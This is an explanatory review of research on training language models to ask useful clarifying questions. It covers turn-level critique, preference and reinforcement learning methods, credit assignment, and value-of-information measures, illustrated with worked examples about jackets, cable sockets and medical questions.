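# Can turn-level critique teach language models to ask the right questions?

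## Conversations, feedback and how a model learns from them

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks before answering, because the request leaves out something the answer depends on. People ask such questions constantly, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly answer straight away. Suppose a shopper looks across a room at four jackets, each in a different size, and types "What size is that jacket?" The assistant replies "Medium", which is the size of the jacket nearest the door, but the shopper meant the one by the window, a large. Asking "Which one do you mean?" would have prevented the mistake. This scene adapts an example from Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), who built a shopping game around it in *When to Ask, When to Answer*.

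Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured how rarely models ask. They took real requests to a commercial assistant, removed the goal or the details from each, and gave the vague versions to seven models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among them. No model asked a question on more than 10.8% of the requests. (All three have since had successors, for which the figure may differ.)

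Developers shape habits like this one largely through feedback. A person or another model judges what the model wrote, and training makes the approved kind of message more likely. Questions are hard to judge this way because their benefit shows only after a reply. When the assistant asks "Which one do you mean?", the shopper still doesn't know the size of the jacket. Can feedback on single messages teach a model to ask the right questions, or does the signal have to come from the end of the conversation?

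A turn is one assistant message and the reply to it. The history is everything said before the message being judged. An episode is one whole conversation, from the first request to the final answer. Turn-level critique is a judgement of one assistant message for use in training. It can be a written comment, a score, a preference between two messages, or a bare plus or minus. An outcome reward is a single score for the whole episode, given at its end.

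### The conversation as a decision problem

Researchers usually model such a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequence of choices made without seeing everything that matters. The assistant needs a fact $s^*$ that is hidden from it. At turn $t$, it uses the history $h_t$ to pick an action $a_t$, either asking a question or giving an answer, which ends the episode. If it asks, the reply $o_t$ is added to the history. The final answer receives a score $R$.

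The hidden fact can be which jacket the shopper has in mind. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019, and the assistant has to find out which year the user means. The hidden fact can also be a diagnosis, as in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's medical task, the model gets a short case description and a fixed set of possible answers, then questions a simulated patient to find the right one.

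The model's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible hidden facts after a given history. With four jackets and no further clue, each jacket has a probability of one quarter. After the reply "the one by the window", one jacket has nearly all the probability. Researchers can't read a belief directly off a language model, so they use different workarounds. Khebour and Krishnaswamy keep the belief outside the model, as a list of candidates from which a small program removes those that contradict the replies. Zou and colleagues have the model state its confidence in each candidate after every reply, and treat the number as a measurement that need not match any true inner belief. Li and colleagues use no explicit belief and let the model act on the history alone.

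The score determines what counts as good behaviour. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With four candidates, a blind guess scores $\frac{1}{4}(1) + \frac{3}{4}(-1) = -0.5$ on average, while asking one question that identifies the right candidate and then answering correctly scores 0.9. With only one candidate, such as a single jacket in the room, the same question only lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. The turn with the question scores −0.1, and the gain comes later, with the answer. A learner that judged each turn by its own score would therefore learn not to ask. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result is the problem of credit assignment.

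Training needs thousands of such episodes, so a program called a user simulator normally plays the user. In the jacket game, the simulator is a script that always replies truthfully about the one attribute in question. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o and give it the user's true intent. Both simulators are more cooperative than many real users, who can be vague or wrong, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge.

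### When to ask and what to ask

A model can recognize when it should ask a question and still ask a bad one. Deciding when to ask means choosing between asking and answering, while deciding what to ask means choosing among possible questions. Suppose a user mentions a jacket and could mean any of four. "How can I help you with the jacket?" comes at the right time but doesn't help identify which jacket the user means. "Which one do you mean?" is a better question, but it would be unnecessary if there were only one jacket in the room.

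Zhang, Bao and colleagues measured how often a model asks questions separately from how much those questions recover. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B an instruction that encouraged it to ask, its rate of asking on the vaguest requests rose from 2.0% to 47.2%. Its rate on requests that were already complete also rose, from 1.6% to 42.8%, so it had little sense of when a question was needed. Its questions did not improve either. In the conversations where it asked, the number of missing facts it recovered per turn barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38.

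Some training methods treat when to ask and what to ask as separate skills. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's system, a frozen language model writes both a candidate question and a candidate answer, and a small trainable chooser picks between them, so training changes only when the system asks. Li and colleagues train both skills at once but with separate signals. The model receives a bonus or penalty at the end of the episode based on whether the request was ambiguous, and a reward for each question based on how much the reply helped.

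A useful reply improves the answer only if the model uses it. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore measures the decision to ask separately from the quality of the answer that follows. This matters for credit assignment because a good question gets no reward at the end of an episode if the model ignores the user's reply.

### How training changes a model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model reads example conversations, and training adjusts its weights to make each next piece of the example text more probable. To teach a model to ask questions this way, someone has to supply examples in which asking is the right response. SFT also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, its loss treats an unneeded question and a wrong answer alike, as mismatches with the example.

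Preference training asks for less, since a judge only has to say which of two messages is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare pairs of responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, fitted so that

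$$p(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high $r$, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lambert notes that in the standard setup, an episode is one prompt and one response, and the response does not affect the next prompt. Multi-turn versions exist, but the standard setup has no later turn in which asking a question could lead to a better response.

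Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Let $g(y)$ be the change that training has made to the log-probability of a response $y$, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a setting for how closely the model must stay near its starting point. The loss falls as the gap widens between the two responses, each measured against its starting probability. Widening the gap is all it asks for. In practice, according to Lambert, both probabilities often drop, the rejected one further.

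Policy-gradient methods let the model act, score what happens and adjust. Their basic update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ to make the action $a_t$ more likely. The factor in front, the advantage $A_t$, measures how much better the action did than the average alternative from the same point. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. Almost all disputes about how to reward questions are about how to set $A_t$.

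Two algorithms dominate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra model, the critic, to predict the score from each point onwards, and computes the advantage from how far events departed from the prediction. It also cuts off the push once an action's probability has moved a set distance, so that no single batch changes the model too much. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, is typically as large as the model itself. It has the model try the same prompt several times and compares the attempts:

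$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model plays the jacket episode four times. It guesses wrongly once (−1) and rightly once (+1). In the third attempt it asks a useful question and then answers correctly (0.9), and in the fourth it does the same but adds a pointless second question (0.8). The mean is 0.425, and the advantages are about −1.73, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.45. The lucky guess gets the highest advantage, but this is noise, because over many groups only a quarter of guesses would be right. In the fourth attempt, the useful question and the pointless one both get 0.45, because GRPO gives one advantage to everything the model wrote in an episode. Khebour and Krishnaswamy describe this case. The 0.1 penalty still discourages pointless questions, since episodes without them score slightly higher, but the effect is small compared with the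 noise.

### From a critique to a training signal

Suppose an assistant replies "Medium", and a judge objects that four jackets match the request, so the assistant should have asked which one the user meant. Training can use this objection to update the model's weights in several ways.

The model can rewrite its message in response to the comment, producing "Which one do you mean?", and then train on the rewrite with supervised fine-tuning. This is the only method that uses the wording of the critique rather than just its verdict. Lambert lists critiques among the kinds of supervision that stronger models now routinely give weaker ones. The judge can also combine the two messages into a preference pair, with the question marked as preferred, for use in DPO or in training a reward model.

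The verdict can also become a reward, a number attached to that turn. *When and What to Ask* (2026) produces such rewards with a judge that has a list of the points missing from the request and records which of them the model's questions covered. Training then has to combine the turn rewards with the score for the episode. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes one method, MT-GRPO, which compares each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other attempts, adds up the results from the current turn to the end, and adds the advantage from the outcome. A high reward on the third turn therefore also raises the advantages of the first two turns, which may have led to it.

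Finally, the critique can alter the advantage directly, without changing the rewards. This idea predates language models. COACH, an early algorithm that Lambert describes, used human approval and disapproval to tune the advantage function. Zou and colleagues mark each question in an episode plus, minus or neutral and replace $A_t$ with $A_t + \lambda u_t$, where $u_t$ is $1/P$ for each of the $P$ plus marks and $-1/N$ for each of the $N$ minus marks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With one approved question and two disapproved ones, the values of $u_t$ are 1, −½ and −½. They sum to zero, so the critique shifts credit between turns of the same episode, and it works only when the episode contains both plus and minus marks.

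Each of these routes can be used alongside an outcome reward, and developers mix them. The technical report on *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a voice model, describes feedback on complete dialogues, on single turns, and at milestones in between. At each milestone, the system saves the state of the conversation and compares several continuations from that point.

### What the judge can see

The form of a critique probably matters less than the information its author had. History-only feedback comes from a judge who sees only the conversation so far and the message being judged. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes this as standard practice in preference collection, where annotators read the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next message. In the jacket shop, such a judge compares "Medium" with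 "Which one do you mean?" and can count the jackets, but has to imagine what the shopper would say next.

Hindsight feedback rates a question by the user's actual reply. If the shopper says "the one by the window", the reply rules out three candidates and the question gets a plus. If the shopper says "never mind", it gets a minus. Zou and colleagues label medical questions the same way. "What medicines are you taking?" is informative if the patient names a drug and uninformative if the patient cannot answer. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) likewise uses the user's next message to credit what the assistant did just before it. However, a single reply can make a question look better than it is. "Is it the one by the window?" leaves one candidate for this shopper, but would have left three for a shopper who wanted any of the others.

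Lookahead feedback simulates how the conversation would continue. Zhang, Knox and Choi simulate several users who send the same words but mean different things, and prefer the message that leaves the most users with the right answer. For example, if four simulated shoppers each had a different jacket in mind, "Which one do you mean?" would lead all four to the right size, while "Medium" would be right for only one. When a question and a direct answer tie, they prefer the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues combine lookahead with hindsight by summing the number of new facts in the reply and an estimate of how well the rest of the conversation goes.

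Any of these judges may also have privileged information during training, meaning facts hidden from the assistant, such as the true diagnosis. Zou and colleagues need it for a second kind of mark, which records whether the model's stated confidence in the correct answer rose after a reply. In the jacket example, the judge would check whether the model's stated confidence in the jacket by the window rose after the shopper mentioned the window. A history-only judge with the same knowledge could tell at once that "Is it the one by the window?" will succeed. But privileged information can also mislead. If the assistant had replied "Large" without asking, a judge who knew which jacket the shopper meant would see a correct answer rather than the one-in-four guess that a judge with only the assistant's information would see.

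## What makes a question the right one to ask

A judge needs a standard for telling a good question from a bad one. Decision theory has offered one since 1966, when Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, worked out what a construction company should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract. In a simplified version, the job costs the company 100, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 110 or 150. Without the spy, the company can bid just under 110 and always win, for a profit of about 10, or bid just under 150 and win half the time, for an average profit of 25. With the spy, it bids just under the true figure and makes (10 + 50)/2 = 30 on average. The spy's information is therefore worth 5, the difference between the company's best average profit with it and without it.

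A user's reply can play the part of the spy's report. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use Howard's difference to define the value of asking a question $a$ after a history $h$. With $R(y)$ for the score of a final answer $y$, the value of information is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[R(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[R(y) \mid h].$$

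The first term is the score from hearing the reply $o$ and then giving whichever answer looks best, averaged over the replies the user might give. The second is the best expected score from answering now. In the jacket shop, guessing among the four jackets scores −0.5 on average and answering after "Which one do you mean?" scores 1, so the question raises the expected score by 1.5, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

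This value can't be negative, because the assistant could ignore the reply and do as well as before. It is positive only if some possible reply would change the assistant's answer.

### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Many systems choose questions by a different measure, information gain, which Dennis Lindley applied to scientific experiments in 1956. It is the expected fall in the entropy $H$ of the belief $b$:

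$$\mathrm{IG}(a \mid h) = H(b_h) - \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\big[H(b_{h,a,o})\big], \qquad H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s).$$

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain, 1 when yes and no are equally likely, and 2 when the user could equally well mean any of four jackets. The user's answer to "Which one do you mean?" reduces the assistant's uncertainty from 2 bits to 0, so the question has an information gain of 2 bits.

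Now suppose all four jackets are medium. The question still gains 2 bits, but the assistant would answer "Medium" whatever the shopper replied, so the value of information is zero. Pranav M R and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The request doesn't specify the food or the type of wood for the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

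The two measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose 5% of patients are allergic to a standard drug, which scores −50 for them and 1 for everyone else. A weaker drug scores 0.5 for all patients. If the doctor asks nothing, the weaker drug is the better choice. Asking about the allergy raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, so the question is worth 0.475. Its information gain is only 0.29 bits, because the answer is nearly always no. Asking whether the patient's birthday falls in the first half of the year gains almost a full bit, but it is worth nothing because the answer has no bearing on which drug to give.

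The choice of question depends heavily on which hidden fact the entropy refers to. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, describe a case that can be adapted to the shop. There are 100 jackets, 99 of them medium and one large, and the assistant can only ask "Is it this one?" about one jacket at a time. Asking about the large jacket settles the size in one question. But if the assistant chooses questions by how many jackets it expects them to rule out, all 100 look equally good, and it needs about 50 questions on average. Measuring uncertainty about the size instead of the jacket fixes this case. Anyone who bases a training reward on information gain also has to choose which hidden fact to measure uncertainty about.

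### Ranking real clarification questions

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied Howard's idea to questions in ordinary language. In its running example, someone on a forum for Ubuntu, an operating system, asks for help configuring environment variables. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a better question than "What is the make of your wifi card?", which is bad because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether the person runs one exact version, kernel and processor type is also bad, because a "no" would rule out very little.

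They score a question $q$ about a post $p$ by adding up, over possible answers $a$, the probability of the answer times the usefulness of the post with that answer added:

$$\sum_a P(a \mid p,q)\,U(p+a).$$

Unlike the definition above, this one doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands. This doesn't change how questions rank, since the subtracted amount would be the same for every question. But it means an assistant can't use the score to decide whether to ask at all.

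To estimate the two factors, Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 posts from three technical forums, each with a reader's question and the original poster's reply. For a given post, their system finds ten similar ones and uses their questions and answers as candidates. One neural network estimates how likely each answer is, and another estimates how useful it would be. The second network is trained to score the question and answer that actually followed a post as 1 and the borrowed ones as 0. Its usefulness score therefore measures how closely a question and answer resemble what people wrote on these forums, and the training data doesn't include whether anyone then solved the problem.

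Ten experts marked the best question and all acceptable questions for 500 posts, with two experts on each post. Rao and Daumé's system weighs possible answers to each question, and 27.7% of the time its top choice was a question that at least one expert had called best. The figure was 25.2% for a network with the same inputs that didn't weigh possible answers, and 17.5% for a random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the question that a reader had originally asked from the candidates, the neural systems no longer differed significantly. This leaves only weak evidence that weighing possible answers helps.

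The experts' disagreement is more relevant to turn-level critique. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached only 0.15 on which question was best and 0.58 on which questions were acceptable. They saw only the post, as a history-only judge would. Such labels could probably teach a model to avoid poor questions, but a label for the single best question would be mostly noise.

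### Two questions that only work together

The value of information, as defined above, is the value of asking one question and then answering immediately. Pranav M R and colleagues note that a question can also be useful because its answer makes a later question useful. This can matter a lot, even in a tiny example.

An assistant has to recommend either a plain cable or an adapter to connect a laptop to a monitor. Each device has either an old or a new type of socket, with even chances and independently of the other. The cable is right if the sockets match and the adapter is right if they differ. The assistant can ask two of these three questions:

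- A: Does the laptop have the new socket?
- B: Does the monitor have the new socket?
- C: Do you think the two match? (Users guess right 60% of the time.)

With no questions, the assistant is right 50% of the time. Asking A alone leaves its accuracy at 50%, because the monitor's socket is still equally likely to be of either type. Asking C alone raises it to 60%. Asking A after C keeps it at 60%, because the assistant can't tell whether the sockets match when it knows only one of them, so the user's guess is still the only clue. Asking A and then B raises accuracy to 100%.

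| Questions | Value of first (points) | Value of second (points) | Final success | Information gain of first (bits) | Information gain of second (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 50 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| C, then A | 10 | 0 | 60% | 0.029 | 0 |
| A, then C | 0 | 10 | 60% | 0 | 0.029 |

The values are in percentage points of success, and the information gains measure how much each question reveals about whether the sockets match. A judge who looks one step ahead scores A and B at 0 and C at 10, so the judge approves C and ends up with 60% success.

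Ranking questions by information gain about the match leads to the same mistake. At the start, yes and no are equally likely, so the match has 1 bit of entropy. A and B each gain nothing on their own. C changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the entropy to 0.971 bits, so it gains 0.029 bits and ranks first again.

Measuring uncertainty about both sockets would give the right order here, since A and B then gain 1 bit each and C still gains 0.029. But this brings back the problem of the 100 jackets. If we add ten irrelevant yes/no facts, such as whether the user's desk is white, a question about any of them also gains 1 bit. An assistant that picked two of the twelve facts at random would pick A and B about once in 66 tries.

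### Why the step values still add up

The step values themselves are correct. Let $V(h)$ be the expected success of the best answer the assistant could give right after the history $h$. Each turn $t$ changes this from $V(h_{t-1})$ to $V(h_t)$, and over $T$ turns the changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})\big] = V(h_T) - V(h_0).$$

Every term in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the two ends of this telescoping sum remain. For A and then B, the sum is 0 + 50 = 100 − 50, and for C and then A, it is 10 + 0 = 60 − 50. The assistant can't influence its starting point $V(h_0)$, so choosing questions to maximize the expected sum is the same as maximizing final success. The judge in the cable example goes wrong by maximizing each term alone. Entropy telescopes too, and the information gains for A and then B add up to the full 1 bit.

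How a training method uses the step values therefore matters as much as how it computes them. A method that adds later values to earlier turns gives A a credit of 50 and C a credit of 10, while one that gives each turn only its own value gives A 0 and C 10. Even the first kind of method can fail if it rescales the values before adding them. Suppose a model makes two attempts, one with A and then B, the other with C and then A. If the method rescales each turn's values to have the same spread, as GRPO does with the scores of whole episodes, the first turn's values become −1 for A and +1 for C, and the second turn's become +1 for B and −1 for A. Both attempts then total zero, so the method no longer distinguishes a gain of 50 points from a gain of 10.

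The credit a question deserves also depends on what the model does next. Suppose that after A, the model asks B with probability $p$ and otherwise wastes its second question. It then succeeds $50 + 50p$ percent of the time. Opening with C succeeds 60% of the time, so A is the better opening only if $p$ is above 0.2. A model early in training may rarely follow A with B. Perfectly accurate credit would then train it to open with C, unless it also learned to follow A with B in time.

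### When looking one step ahead is nearly enough

People choose questions one at a time because planning whole sequences is hard. Golovin and colleagues note that even getting reasonably close to the best plan is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. So it is important to know when choosing one question at a time is safe.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition. Let $\Delta(a \mid h)$ be the expected benefit of asking $a$ after history $h$, on whatever measure of progress the assistant uses. The measure is adaptive submodular if

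$$\Delta(a \mid h) \ge \Delta(a \mid h')$$

whenever $h'$ contains everything in $h$ and possibly more. In other words, a question never becomes more useful because of what the assistant has already learned. If benefits are also never negative, always choosing the best next question achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best plan with the same number of questions achieves on average.

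Suppose the best plan uses $k$ questions. At any point, asking all $k$ would close the remaining gap to that plan's result. Asking a question later never makes it more useful, so the best next question closes at least $1/k$ of the gap on average. Choosing the best question at each step therefore leaves at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap after $k$ steps, which is always below $1/e$.

A weaker guarantee holds even when the judge makes some errors. If the judge always picks a question with at least half the benefit of the best one, the assistant still gets at least 39% of the best plan's result. With an accurate judge and twice as many questions as the best plan, the assistant gets at least 86%. These bounds are encouraging for turn-level critique, as long as the condition holds.

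It fails in the cable example, because B is worth 0 at the start and 50 after A. Choosing one step at a time gains 10 of the 50 available points (20%), far below the guarantee. If users guessed right only 51% of the time, the assistant would still choose C first and gain just 1 point. Golovin and colleagues built a larger family of similar cases, in which one test is worthless alone but makes a fast search possible. With 1,024 hypotheses, the good plan needs 10 tests, while choosing each test by its immediate value or information gain takes about 256 on average.

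Whether the condition holds depends on the measure as well as the questions. Suppose two yes/no questions together identify one of four jackets. The assistant's chance of guessing right goes from 25% to 50% to 100%, so the second question adds more than the first and the condition fails. The share of jackets ruled out goes from 0% to 50% to 75%, so the second question adds less. Golovin and Krause prove that the total probability of the ruled-out candidates is adaptive submodular when replies are error-free. Picking each question for its immediate gain on this measure is therefore close to the best plan for finding the one true candidate.

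For tasks where several candidates call for the same action, Golovin and colleagues propose another measure. They take all pairs of candidates that call for different actions, weight each pair by the product of its probabilities, and count a pair as settled once a reply rules out at least one of the two. They prove that this measure is adaptive submodular and that the number of tests stays within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. However, it does not fix the problem in the cable example. C settles 76% of the weight and A settles 75%, so an assistant using this measure would ask C, then A, then B. The wasted question is tolerable if the assistant can ask three, but with a limit of two it still ends at 60%.

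A simulation also compared the measures on the task of finding out which of four economic theories described a simulated person, by asking the person to choose between two lotteries at a time. With noisy replies, selecting each pair of lotteries by its immediate value of information did significantly worse than selecting at random, while selecting by information gain did better than random. When a single reply rarely changes the decision, value of information gives almost no guidance about what to ask next, but information gain can still measure partial progress.

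### Before and after the answer

The value of information is an average over the replies a user might give, so a question can look much better or worse once the actual reply is in. Suppose an Ubuntu problem has two possible fixes, each right for one of two equally likely versions, and 80% of users know which version they have. Asking for the version raises expected success from 50% to 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, a gain of 40 percentage points. If the user replies "No idea, it came with the laptop," the chance of success stays at 50%, but the question was still the right one to ask. Similarly, a lucky yes can make a question like "Is it the one by the window?" look better than it was.

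Hindsight feedback that measures the size of each improvement is accurate on average, because its average over many users equals the question's expected value before the user answers. In any one conversation, the measurement depends partly on luck. Feedback that records only a plus or a minus is inaccurate even on average, because it counts how often a question helps and not how much. It would rank a question that helps a little 80% of the time above one that prevents a disaster 30% of the time.

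The size of an improvement also has two reasonable definitions, which can disagree about a single reply. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user who wanted a figure from a table covering 2018 and 2019 means 2019. It asks a yes-or-no question. A yes would make 2019 certain, and a no would lower it to 40%. (For these to average out at 90%, a yes must have a probability of 5/6.) If the user says no, the assistant switches to 2018, with a 60% chance of being right.

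This reply lowered expected success from 90% to 60%. But switching away from 2019 gained 20 points, because staying with it would now succeed only 40% of the time. After a yes, expected success rises by 10 points, and there is no gain from switching because the answer stays the same. Averaged over the possible replies, the change in expected success and the gain from switching are both 3.3 points, which is the question's value of information. But a judge who rewarded rising confidence would penalize the question in the one case where it changed the answer. The telescoping sum uses the change in expected success, so it too will contain negative terms in some good conversations.

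### The same question at another turn

A question's value depends on the conversation so far. In the jacket shop, "Which one do you mean?" is worth 1.5 at turn 1 but nothing at turn 5, after the shopper has pointed to the jacket by the window. In the cable example, the value of question B rises from 0 to 50 points once the assistant knows the answer to A.

In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a guessing game in which a question's value is easy to measure. A model has to find a secret number, between 1 and 100 in training, by asking about its properties. Most of the model's reward for a question is the share of remaining candidates that the reply rules out. "Is it even?" rules out half the numbers if asked first, but none if the model already knows that the number is a multiple of four.

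They also prove that for any number of turns $d$, there is a task that a model can always solve if it takes its current belief into account, but solves with a probability of at most $2^{1-d}$ if it goes only by the turn number and the visible state of the task. For five turns, that is at most 1 in 16. These tasks were made for the proof, and the effect is presumably smaller in ordinary conversations. Still, a judge who rated "Is it even?" the same way at every turn would be badly wrong at some of them.

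### What asking costs

Each question takes the user's time and patience. If this cost is $c$, a single question is worth asking when its value of information is greater than $c$. The question in the jacket shop is well worth asking, since its value of information is 1.5 and its cost is 0.1. When costs differ, as when one question needs a blood test and another a one-word reply, Golovin and Krause divide each question's expected benefit by its cost and choose the question with the highest ratio.

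A penalty for each question makes one-step judgements more harmful. Suppose each question in the cable example carries a 1-point penalty. A judge looking one step ahead approves C for a net gain of 9 and then stops, because A and B each appear to lose a point. Without C on the list, this judge would approve no question, although asking both A and B gains 50 points and loses only 2 in penalties.

The full standard has to include the questions still to come. Let $W_n(h)$ be the best expected result after history $h$ when the assistant may ask up to $n$ more questions. With none left, $W_0(h) = V(h)$. Otherwise,

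$$W_n(h) = \max\Big\{V(h),\ \max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\big[W_{n-1}(h,a,o)\big] - c\Big\}.$$

The assistant should answer if the first term is larger. If the second is larger, the right question is the $a$ that achieves the maximum. In the cable example with a penalty of 1 point, opening with A leads to 98, and opening with C leads to 59.

The value of a question also depends on what happens when the assistant doesn't ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), whose assistant estimates these values during the conversation, counts the effort of reading a question, writing a reply and receiving a wrong result. It also allows for users who correct a wrong result without being asked. Suppose an assistant draws one of four equally likely versions of a picture, and each message from the user takes 0.1 units of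 effort. Asking first always takes 0.1 units. Drawing first needs a correction three times out of four, so it takes 0.075 units on average and is slightly better if a wrong draft does no other harm. This works only where the user can recognize the mistake. The shopper who hears "Medium" doesn't know the size of the jacket, so has no reason to object.

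## Why judges who see only the conversation so far may undervalue questions

If history-only judges undervalue questions, models trained on their ratings should ask too little. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Common preference data rate a single reply, given the conversation before it.
2. A question's benefit comes in later turns and depends on what the user answers.
3. Judges who see only the history estimate this benefit badly.
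4. Training makes highly rated kinds of message more common.
5. Trained models therefore ask too few questions, or bad ones.

The cable example shows why a question's benefit can come late. Asking about the laptop's socket (A) gains nothing until the assistant also asks about the monitor's (B). Asking for the user's guess (C) brings the largest immediate gain but leads to a worse result. The other premises are claims about how people collect data, how well judges judge and what training does.

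### What annotators see

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Each comparison shows a conversation and two candidates for the last assistant message, written by different models. Three to five annotators independently mark which candidate is better and by how much. The conversation stops at that message, so nobody learns whether a question would have received a useful answer.

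The way Wang and colleagues built the longer conversations may also make questions look bad. The user's messages came from real chats, but other models rewrote the assistant's earlier messages. If one of these models asked a question, the user's next message would rarely answer it, because the user had written that message in reply to something else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some conversations were unnatural, though they found this rare when they inspected about a hundred.

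Newer datasets use the same format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to read two answers side by side and choose the one they would prefer to receive. When ten of them repeated the task three days later, they chose the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons, so a single rating of this kind is also noisy.

The first premise is true of much preference data but not all of it. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate each turn of conversations with text and images, then rate each conversation as a whole. Judge models trained on one kind of rating could partly predict the other, but predicting conversation ratings from turn ratings was harder than the reverse.

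### Whether a judge can foresee the benefit

In principle, a history-only judge can value a question correctly, because the value of information is an average over possible replies, which the judge can estimate before the user answers. A support technician who reads "Does the laptop have the new socket?" would expect the question about the monitor to come next. This is a serious objection to the third premise, but even the technician has to guess what the model will do. In the cable example, A is the better opening only if the model follows it with B often enough, and the history may not show how often it will.

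In a direct test, judges would rate each question after seeing only the conversation so far. Researchers would then continue the conversations and compare the ratings with how much each question helped. Most of the evidence is less direct.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that annotators reward. They turned the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers and subtracted one from the other. A small neural network then broke these differences down into recurring features, and a language model described each feature in words. In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, one feature was giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions. With length held constant, this made a response 7 percentage points more likely to be preferred. The annotators may have been right to prefer advice, because the models of that time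 may have asked many poor questions.

AI judges have shown a similar preference. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports that in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones contained questions. These figures count every question, including any unrelated to clarification.

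Other studies have judges rate the clarifying questions themselves. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), people and a GPT-based judge agreed on 84% of ratings, well above chance. But judges can agree on ratings that have little to do with whether a question helps later. The judge in *SpeakRL* (2025), for example, gives a question 1 or 0 for qualities such as relevance, precision and specificity. "What type of wood is the table?" would probably pass if asked about a picture of a family having breakfast, even though the answer rarely matters.

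Judges may also be better at spotting bad questions than at picking the best one. In *CLAIM* (2026), people and GPT-5 compared the outputs of a system trained to clarify with those of other models. Ties became more common against stronger models, because people often found both outputs similarly useful. Similarly, Rao and Daumé's experts agreed far more on which questions were acceptable than on which was best.

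Another way to test foresight is to predict what users do next. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a user's message whether their next message would move the conversation forward, clear something up or correct a misunderstanding. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51, and a small model trained on chat logs reached 0.61. Neither model was given the assistant's reply, as a preference judge is, and newer models may do better.

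People who know what is missing want the assistant to ask. Zhang and colleagues showed two annotators 100 vague requests, each next to the complete request it came from. Each annotator thought the assistant should ask in at least 96% of cases. But seeing the complete requests made the missing details easy to notice, and a judge who sees only the vague version may accept a plausible guess.

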